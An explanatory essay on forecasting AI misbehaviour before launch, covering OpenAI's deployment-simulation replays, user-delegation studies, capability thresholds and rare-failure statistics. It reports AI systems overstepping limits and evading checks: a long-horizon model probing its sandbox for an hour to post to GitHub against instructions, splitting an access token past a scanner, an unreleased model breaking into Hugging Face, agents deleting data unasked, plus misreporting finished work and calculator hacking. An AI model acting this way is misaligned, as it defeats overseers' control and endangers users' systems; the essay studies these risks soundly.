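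For supporters of deployment simulation, the most important number in the study is 2.5. It suggests that the change in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 moved none of the 20 rates by more than a factor of about 2.5. If a developer expected 10 flagged replies and got 25, the error would be unwelcome, but a safety margin could allow for it.

Given the split, task shift can't explain most of the 21-fold miss, but it could explain much of the smaller misses. The forecast for emotional reliance, for example, was too low by a factor of three. If new conversations had at most a 2.5-fold effect, they could explain most of that miss but not all of it. This category covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the assistant, so its rate could rise if more people confided in ChatGPT.

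The conversation factor also depends on the assistant as well as the user, because each replayed conversation can include the assistant's earlier replies. GPT-5.2 wrote those replies in one set and GPT-5.4 wrote them in the other. If GPT-5.4 flattered the user earlier in a conversation, the next reply may go wrong for that reason rather than because the user brought a different task. This could make the effect of task shift look larger or smaller than it was.

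Timing matters more, because the team measured GPT-5.4's actual rates during the second and third weeks after launch. That is long enough to detect users who arrive with the new model or immediately try something different, but too short to detect much escalation. For instance, the looser supervision that Anthropic found among experienced Claude Code users came after hundreds of sessions, more than most people could complete in three weeks.

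The rates, and therefore the 2.5-fold limit, also measure how often the model misbehaves, not how much harm results. A fabricated fact counts as one flagged reply whether it concerns a pub quiz or a drug dose. If users moved from quizzes to doses and the model fabricated equally often in both, the forecast would be just as accurate, but the rate of harm would rise.

Williams and colleagues also compared how much each rate changed from one release to the next with how much it changed while a single model was in use. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent ones, but the categories that varied most did so more between deployments. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. If the comparison is right, behaviour does not usually change sharply at a launch, and conversations from the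 last few weeks should predict better than a sample spread over months. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January, so even the newest were almost six weeks old when measurement of the outcomes began on 12 March.

### A test with much older conversations

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to test whether outside researchers could use the method without private data. The experiment also shows the effect of a badly outdated task mix.

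Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat conversations were roughly two to three years old and came from a different group of people, yet the average error was only about 40% larger. This is good evidence that many kinds of misbehaviour do not depend very closely on what people ask about in a given year.

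Prediction errors differ greatly between categories, which the average doesn't show. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. In the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors may account for much of that figure, because the average error for each of the three GPT-5 models in the main study was less than threefold.

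Sheahan and Carroll found that predictions were worst where current use has moved furthest from WildChat. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Conversations this short can hardly show how a model behaves forty steps into a research task. The age of the data may not be the only problem, since misbehaviour with tools, such as calculator hacking, is also hard to reproduce from recent conversations. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if slow changes in familiar tasks make a forecast slightly worse and entirely new kinds of task make it much worse.

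### Extending the method to coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and what it does next depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original session. An unreleased model allowed to act on the live systems could delete the data or leak the passwords that the test was meant to protect.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Given a real session and a simulated one, a third model then tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time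 when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. A replay with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released, gave higher rates in most categories. Replays are likely to be least realistic when the new model approaches a task very differently from the old one, because the original session is then less useful, and this is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

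The sample is also limited to sessions by OpenAI's own staff for which the team had the full state of the code. Software engineers at an AI company probably give agents different work than a car rental business does, and notice different mistakes.

### Use in later system cards

OpenAI has used the method for several launches. In April, two months before publishing the study, it included results in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), calling the process "still experimental" and acknowledging that its biases were sometimes significant. By July it was confident enough to present the results as forecasts in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, and inadequate replies on mental health about 40% less often.

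OpenAI got these figures by replaying the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both models and comparing the results. This is a sensible way to remove simulation faults that affect both models equally. But because both models face the same tasks, the comparison measures how much the model has changed and excludes task shift. Using it to predict what will happen after launch requires assuming that the conversations won't change.

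The simulation seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. As replay errors shrink, changes in users' tasks will account for a larger share of the remaining error. OpenAI could not measure that share for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since April to score the earlier forecasts fairly. When it published the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.4 was the only ChatGPT release for which it had scored forecasts fixed before anyone saw the outcomes.

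Some evidence from agents supports this view. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees began using the model, monitoring showed increases of similar size. But some of the replayed sessions came from staff use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast already included some of the tasks that people bring to the new model. A developer would not have those sessions before letting anyone use the model.

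In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for such serious actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. All three cards warn that results from employees' sessions do not directly measure safety among outside customers, because the two groups use the models differently.

### Missing users and new capabilities

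The main study has similar gaps. It covers ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. It leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, Codex, and conversations with attached files. It also leaves out Temporary Chats, which people may choose for matters they don't want on record.

These omissions probably affect estimates of hazard more than estimates of volume. If a company using OpenAI's models through the API had an accident like the one at PocketOS, the sample would have included none of the sessions leading up to it. The finding that conversations change slowly comes from consumer chat, where an assistant has few ways to damage anything directly.

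The releases were also close together. GPT-5.1 came about three months after GPT-5, GPT-5.2 about a month after that, and GPT-5.4 about three months later. All were reasoning models in one series, and people mostly used them through the same product. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model lets people do. In its summary of the study, OpenAI calls shifts in what users ask "a major concern", especially if users adapt to new abilities.

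A new product can cause such a step without a new model. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Past chats contain few examples of the tasks people will give an agent that keeps working while they sleep, and a larger sample of the same chats would not help much. For familiar tasks, sample size does limit what the method can detect. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, although sampling rare cases more heavily might lower that limit.

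The audit for new misbehaviour also depends on past tasks. It would have found calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period, before GPT-5.1 was released. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common and appeared in ordinary chats.

In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them to GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it off the public internet.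 Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted the results to GitHub. In another failure, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled it later.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether deployment simulation was among the evaluations that missed these failures, so the episode doesn't show that the method failed. It does illustrate why replaying old conversations could miss such failures. If the old model stopped when the sandbox blocked it, the session contains no record of what would have happened had it kept working for another hour, and a replay of a single turn would have to simulate that hour from scratch. People also have little reason to set a day-long task for a model that gives up after ten minutes, so old conversations may include few such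 tasks.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. It then replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong to check whether the new safeguards would catch the behaviour. They caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI had these sessions to replay because employees had already used the new model.

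## The view that people keep hazardous work to themselves

Records of past use contain only the work that people chose to hand over. On a more reassuring view of task shift, they kept back most of the work that could do serious damage. Someone who lets an agent write a test script may still change customer records by hand, or at least read the agent's command before running it. If most users behave like this, real use is less dangerous than one would expect from tests on hazardous tasks.

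Suppose a developer assumes that 5% of tasks will touch live customer data and that one in 1,000 of those will end in serious harm. That makes 5 seriously harmful tasks per 100,000. If users keep enough of this work to themselves that it makes up only 1% of tasks, and halve the harm rate by checking the assistant's work, the true figure is 0.5 per 100,000, and the pre-launch estimate is ten times too high. This can happen without users becoming more careful after launch, as long as they are more careful than the developer assumed.

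### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But in Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

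These figures measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the time the model ran. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes, and there would be no gap. METR also tests models with nobody to interrupt them and nothing real to damage. Claude Code users stop the agent to add missing information and can spread one large task over many turns. A 50% chance of success may also be too low for someone who needs the work done properly, so users could have good reason to set shorter tasks even if they aren't worried about damage.

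Anthropic's better evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly over several months instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that the models' ability was not the only limit, and users may have been giving existing models less freedom than those models could have used. But the product was also improving continually, which could produce smooth growth without any change in users' caution.

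Only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample of API traffic appeared irreversible. This is more relevant than the length of runs, because long runs are not necessarily hazardous. It fits the reassuring view that people keep hazardous work to themselves, but it doesn't show how many irreversible actions they chose not to delegate. If users are holding back, they could later hand over riskier work without a new model being released, so no launch would prompt the developer to run new tests.

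### What people say they would withhold

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied 20 computer science students who completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages from the user's computer. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for how well it did, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

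| Task | Stakes, as the researchers framed them | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

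All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", because the students regretted that the agent had acted at all rather than what it had produced. They conclude that users often tolerate imperfect output, but not an unauthorised action that they can't undo or that other people will see. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the drop in trust may reflect poorer work. Poorer work less easily explains why the students' wish to be asked for approval was 1.8 points higher for the email than for any other task. Afterwards, nine students said they would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks.

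Professional developers describe similar limits in the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In 2025, 76% of those who answered said they did not plan to use AI to deploy and monitor software, and 69% did not plan to use it for project planning. A mistake in deployment reaches customers immediately, so the reluctance there fits the reassuring view. But developers' reluctance to use AI for planning, which rarely endangers anything directly, suggests that people also keep work to themselves for other reasons, such as wanting to make the decisions. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample of developers, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

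Companies may have a more lasting reason to withhold work. Chawla, Singh and colleagues argue in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* that better models make fewer mistakes but can still be manipulated. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a file that an agent will read, and a more capable agent can do more damage if it follows them. A company might therefore refuse to let an agent monitor its network for intruders, even if the agent would do the job well when nobody was trying to manipulate it.

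To find out how common such tasks are, Chawla and colleagues had six language models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations. The models estimated how much time or money an expert would save by using AI, and how much risk the AI would add even if the expert checked its work. On average they rated 74 tasks as high-risk, and 70 of those offered a medium productivity gain. About three quarters of the 70 involved protecting computer systems or testing their security. Six human experts reviewed 90 of the 609 tasks and agreed with 93% of the risk ratings, but they saw the models' scores and reasoning first, which probably made them more likely to agree.

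Chawla and colleagues then compared the ratings with records of Claude use. Of the ten most common computer tasks, nine were medium-risk and none was high-risk. The absence of high-risk tasks is weak evidence that companies hold them back, because only 12% of the tasks on the list are high-risk, and ten drawn at random would include none of them about 27% of the time. High-risk tasks were also rare in the rest of the data, which is stronger evidence, but they could be rare because few people do them rather than because companies refuse to hand them over.

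### Whether people act on their reluctance

Someone who says they wouldn't give an assistant a task may still do so when they have work to finish. One student in the OpenClaw study acknowledged telling the agent to send the email, in an instruction that left no room for review, but still thought it should have waited for a person to check the text.

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did instead of asking them. They gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks, each of which involved reading, creating, updating or deleting records in a system for managing a website's posts and user accounts. 23 students had only the ordinary menus, 25 could choose between the menus and an AI assistant, and 25 had both but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. If people keep destructive work for themselves, the students should have used the assistant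 least for deletions.

The students who had the assistant did not keep hazardous work to themselves. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, about the same as for reading. The averages were 0.35 for creating records and 0.25 for updating them, and the differences were not statistically significant. Use depended much more on the student than on the type of task, with differences between individuals accounting for about half of the variation.

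Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because a count of messages doesn't show whether people checked deletions more carefully. The students also had little to lose by deleting a record in an experiment. Still, the researchers warn designers not to assume that users will restrict themselves when an action has serious consequences.

If delegation depends mostly on the person, the mix of users could matter more than how dangerous a task seems. If two people have the same job, but one gives an assistant 80% of every kind of work and the other gives it 10%, the first hands over eight times as many deletions. If a product attracted more people like the first, users would give its assistant more deletions, even if no individual became less careful. A survey of what people consider too dangerous to delegate would not predict this composition effect.

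Few testers refused the dangerous commands in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, which is also evidence against the view that people keep hazardous work to themselves. But neither experiment can show how people behave when a mistake would make them lose their business, which is when caution matters most.

### Whether caution lasts

People may be careful with agents only because agents are new. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that people still mostly monitor agents at work, but that the share of respondents using them there daily rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. Over the same period, the share using no AI tools rose from 14% to 21%, so reluctance did not fade for everyone. The two surveys may have reached different groups of people, and neither figure shows which tasks respondents gave to agents.

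People who use AI more often also tend to trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users of AI trusted it in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. Using AI may build trust, but people who already trust it probably also use it more.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time, but only ten of them and for only two days. They used an agent to schedule a series of seminars with simulated speakers. Their comfort with letting the agent write and send emails without approval rose from about 3 to 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. One participant expected to intervene often at first and then to let the agent act alone once it had proved consistent.

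Comfort did not rise significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. To write these, the agent has to notice what is unclear and judge what to ask, and participants did not think they could write rules for that in advance. This suggests that people become less cautious about routine work first and may stay cautious longer about work that depends on judgement. Long and colleagues also tried the system at three real events, but the two organisers kept the power to approve every action, so the trials don't show whether they would have given it up as they grew more comfortable.

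Some evidence suggests that people become more willing to delegate within a single session. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 students in Milan each saw seven AI answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, they said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar task, use it but check the result, or delegate the task completely. The odds of choosing a more trusting option rose by about 22% with each successive task. From the first task to the seventh, that multiplies the odds by about 3.3, although the data are compatible with anything from 1.1 to 9.3.

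The students' trust ratings did not rise in the same way. They may have become used to the AI or tired, and Chiatti and colleagues treat the trend as exploratory. Most students also meant to stay in control. They chose to check the result in 59% of cases and to delegate completely in only 12%. Even when they reported high trust, they chose to check or reject the AI's help 79% of the time. But these were intentions about an imaginary future task, and choosing to check took no effort because the students never had to do it.

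*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) helps explain why caution might fade slowly. In the study, 240 American adults did three kinds of task: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. For each of 30 questions, participants chose whether to answer themselves or delegate to a simulated AI, and then learned the correct answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate, and less when they were confident in their own ability.

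Participants in the experiment changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. For example, if someone thinks the AI has a 50% chance of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, Bayes' rule would raise their estimate to about 54.5% after one correct answer. At the average rate in the experiment, it would rise to only about 52.4%.

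Users who learn this slowly would stay cautious for longer than the evidence justifies, which supports the reassuring view for a while. They would also be slow to notice when an assistant becomes less reliable. Claude Code users gradually use automatic approval more as they gain experience, which looks like slowly fading caution. However, Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some users may just have taken time to find the setting they wanted.

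### Whether people recognise hazardous tasks

People can keep hazardous work to themselves only if they know which work is hazardous. In the OpenClaw study, the researchers designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes of any task, because a mistake could lead a student to submit the wrong file for a grade. Yet students felt less need to approve the agent's actions in this task than in any other. That was reasonable, since the agent only recommended a file and the student could check it before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people demand control. The tasks differed in too many ways to establish what does, but it seems more likely to be whether an action is irreversible or visible to others.

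People may be quicker to restrain an agent that sends a message than a chat assistant that gives harmful advice, because advice about stopping a medication, for example, does nothing until someone follows it and so may not seem like an action that needs approval. The evidence that people withhold dangerous tasks from agents may therefore have little bearing on the personal conversations that concerned OpenAI after the GPT-4o update.

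Success at one task can also make people overrate an assistant at another. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants who ended a task believing the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate began the next, unrelated task with an estimate about 3 points higher. Someone impressed by its answers about pictures would start the grammar task trusting it too much, since it was wrong 70% of the time there. A programmer who has seen an agent write good code for months might likewise expect it to be as reliable with a live database, though this example is an extrapolation because none of the tasks in the experiment was hazardous.

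Some work looks safe because the damage is hard to see. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found that language models damage documents people give them to work on. People would notice a missing contract immediately, but a wrong figure in an edited one might go unnoticed until somebody relied on it. Even so, most people would probably consider editing a document less risky than deleting one.

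The hazard depends on what an agent can access as well as what the user asks it to do. The PocketOS deletion, for instance, happened during a routine task. A developer who never lets AI deploy software could have the same accident if an agent fixing a minor bug has access to the live system.

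## The view that worst cases matter more than typical use

The PocketOS accident harmed one company and its customers, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions. People who focus on worst cases think this difference in scale matters more than how much risky everyday work users delegate.

Suppose every billion tasks lead to ten accidents that each kill one person, and carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills a million. Accidents would then account for 10 expected deaths and catastrophes for 100. If users delegated twice as much of the work that causes accidents, the total would rise only from 110 to 120, so a developer with limited time should study the catastrophe. However, nobody can check the probability of an unprecedented event against past cases. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, catastrophes would account for only 1 expected death, and everyday use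 would matter more.

Ceiling tests are attractive because they don't require a forecast of how many people will try to cause a catastrophe. In the harm formula, each kind of task contributes p(k) × h(k). If a model can't give serious help with a catastrophic act even when testers push it, it adds almost nothing to h(k), so the share of users who ask for that help does not matter.

### The thresholds in force

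Google DeepMind relies on this argument in its rules for releasing models. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company accepts the risk from any model that reaches none of its capability thresholds, "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection. The table quotes some of these thresholds, with OpenAI's definitions taken from its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. "Uplift" means help beyond what people would have without generative AI.

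| Developer | Threshold | What a model at the threshold could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development |
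| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | give "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift | give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI | High | "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" |
| OpenAI | Critical | "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" |

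OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

These definitions don't include how many people will attempt an attack, but three of the six specify who the attackers are. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and its threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A ceiling test for such a threshold therefore still depends on an assumption about users, though a weaker one than assuming a full task mix.

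The argument is strictly correct only for a model that gives no help. A model just below a threshold may give a little help, which could add up across a very large number of people. In April, Google DeepMind added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some risks, including weapons that could cause "significant but not severe harm". A model could pass every ceiling test and still delete a customer's database, because none of the frameworks is meant to predict everyday accidents.

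Testers may also fail to discover the most a model can do. Google DeepMind gives models extra tools and computing power during tests, and sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches the real ones. It does this partly because outsiders may work harder than the developer to bring out a dangerous ability. But any test result is only a lower limit on what the model can do. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in Constantin's report that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

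### How developers make a threshold judgement

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which is less restricted in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic tested the overall risk of Mythos, so Fable's additional safeguards could not hide a dangerous ability.

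Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had passed its threshold for non-novel weapons, because the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not passed the threshold for novel weapons. That threshold requires the model to replace specialists of whom Anthropic estimates there are only hundreds, and the weapon to be capable of causing a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. If it had judged that the model passed the second threshold, its policy would have required it to extend such protection to a wider range of uses.

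Deciding whether a model has passed a threshold therefore takes much more judgement than scoring a benchmark. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show this. It also changes the thresholds, and in May 2026 it revised the one for novel weapons to more closely match the threat it was concerned about. Two months after the Mythos 5.1 card, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not passed this threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

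Developers can act before this uncertainty is resolved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused work on the model. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. OpenAI could decide that it needed stronger safeguards without knowing how many customers would ask for this.

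### A trial with a fixed task

Thresholds for weapons depend on how much a model helps people in practice, which is hard to judge from written tests. Language models had already outperformed experts on such tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues studied whether the models could also help people in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet, and gave both groups the same tasks, which together modelled a method of producing a virus from its genetic material.

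The group with language models completed the core set of tasks 5.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the other group. That is about four people versus five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

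The researchers chose the tasks and decided at random who got AI help, so differences in ability, recklessness or task difficulty can't explain why the people with AI did better or worse. These explanations are hard to rule out with most usage data. The trial also tested manual skill, which is one of the main obstacles for novices and can't be measured by a written benchmark.

Because the trial fixed the task, it can't show what people would have chosen to do. Someone with an assistant might attempt work they would otherwise have considered impossible, or choose a method the assistant can help with more. If AI left the success rate unchanged but doubled the number of attempts, successes would double, and a trial like this one would still find no effect. The participants were novices, so the result is also weak evidence about trained biologists. The models were more than a year older than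 Mythos 5.1, so the trial does not contradict Anthropic's judgement that its newer model could meaningfully help.

### Once a model passes a threshold

If a model can give serious help, the number of people who ask for it matters again. The expected number of catastrophes in a year is roughly

attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance that such an attempt succeeds

Suppose 200 people a year try to use an assistant for a catastrophic attack, its safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in 1,000 of the rest succeeds. This gives 0.002 catastrophes a year, or one every 500 years. Now suppose the model's reputation attracts five times as many attackers, and the newcomers are skilled enough to raise the share who get past the safeguards from 1% to 5%. The rate rises 25-fold, to one every 20 years, although the model's ability hasn't changed. This composition effect could happen without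 noticeably changing the overall task mix, since 1,000 people are a tiny fraction of an assistant's users.

When Google DeepMind assesses a model that has passed a misuse threshold, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse models of similar ability. It also reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This makes sense if malicious users look for the easiest capable tool. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model is clearly the most capable, or whose safeguards are clearly the weakest, should expect to attract them.

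Safeguards can also change which model handles a hazardous request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a user of Fable 5 asked about certain topics, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic set the safeguards to catch some harmless requests too, so the figure is not an estimate of how many sessions were dangerous. For the requests they catch, the worst case is limited by what the weaker model can do.

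This protection works only where the developer applies it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. There are far fewer contractors than public users, and more is known about them, so the gap was less dangerous than it would have been in the public product. But a developer that assumed its filters covered all use would have underestimated the risk, even with good ceiling tests.

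### Whether malicious users move to the most capable model

Developers' reports on misuse show that some people ask for dangerous help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The people involved ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propagandists, and some sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, as the radio station WDBO reports. Anthropic thinks AI makes cyberattacks more dangerous mainly by letting attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, and less by inventing new exploits. If so, malicious users could do more harm even with a moderately capable model that doesn't pass the highest threshold.

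The report contains little evidence that malicious users rushed to the strongest model. Anthropic names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as the models used in the cases, rather than Fable or Mythos. However, Fable was released to the public only in June, and its stronger safeguards may have discouraged attackers or stopped them before there was a case to describe. Malicious users may also prefer cheaper models, or ones they already know how to manipulate.

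One developer's cases can't show whether attackers move between tools, because that would require following the same people across several companies' products, including models they can download and run privately. Anthropic sees only its own users and describes only some of the attackers it catches. If it catches more in a later year, the reason could be more attackers or better detection. The report therefore shows that attempts happen, but it doesn't give a rate that a developer could put into the formula.

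### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even if nobody moved between tools, developers would have trouble measuring the rarest failures. Suppose that a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, and that the developer examines a random sample of 1 million. The chance that at least one failure appears in the sample is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

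If a failure occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, a developer who checks a random sample of about 1 million will find none about nine times out of ten. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require a sample of about 30 million. Yet if 900 million people each had one conversation a week, there would be about 90 failures every week. Deployment simulation has the same difficulty because it draws on a sample of past conversations. Sampling the riskier conversations more heavily helps only if the developer knows which kinds are likely to produce the failure.

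Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. They score each test query by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this by generating many replies to the same query. If the behaviour consists of a specific text, they can instead calculate the probability that the model assigns to that text. A query can therefore have a score of one in a billion even though nobody has seen the model fail on it.

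The forecast uses only the queries with the highest scores. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises but spreads tiny probabilities over a more manageable range. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest values will then follow a roughly straight line:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

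The researchers fit a line, with parameters a and b, to the highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores. The highest score among n queries should be near the score that 1 in n queries exceeds.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The riskiest query should then have a probability of about 10⁻⁴ among 10,000 queries, 0.2% among 100,000 and 1.7% among a million. In the test, the riskiest query would produce the behaviour only once in a million tries, so testers who read one reply to each query would almost certainly have concluded that the model was safe.

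Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast when several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, would emerge for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This improves considerably on counting failures, but a popular assistant may receive far more than a thousand times as many queries as a developer can score. A small error in the slope of the line causes larger forecast errors the further the forecast extends. Jones and colleagues suggest that future versions should estimate uncertainty and check whether the test queries represent the extreme tail well.

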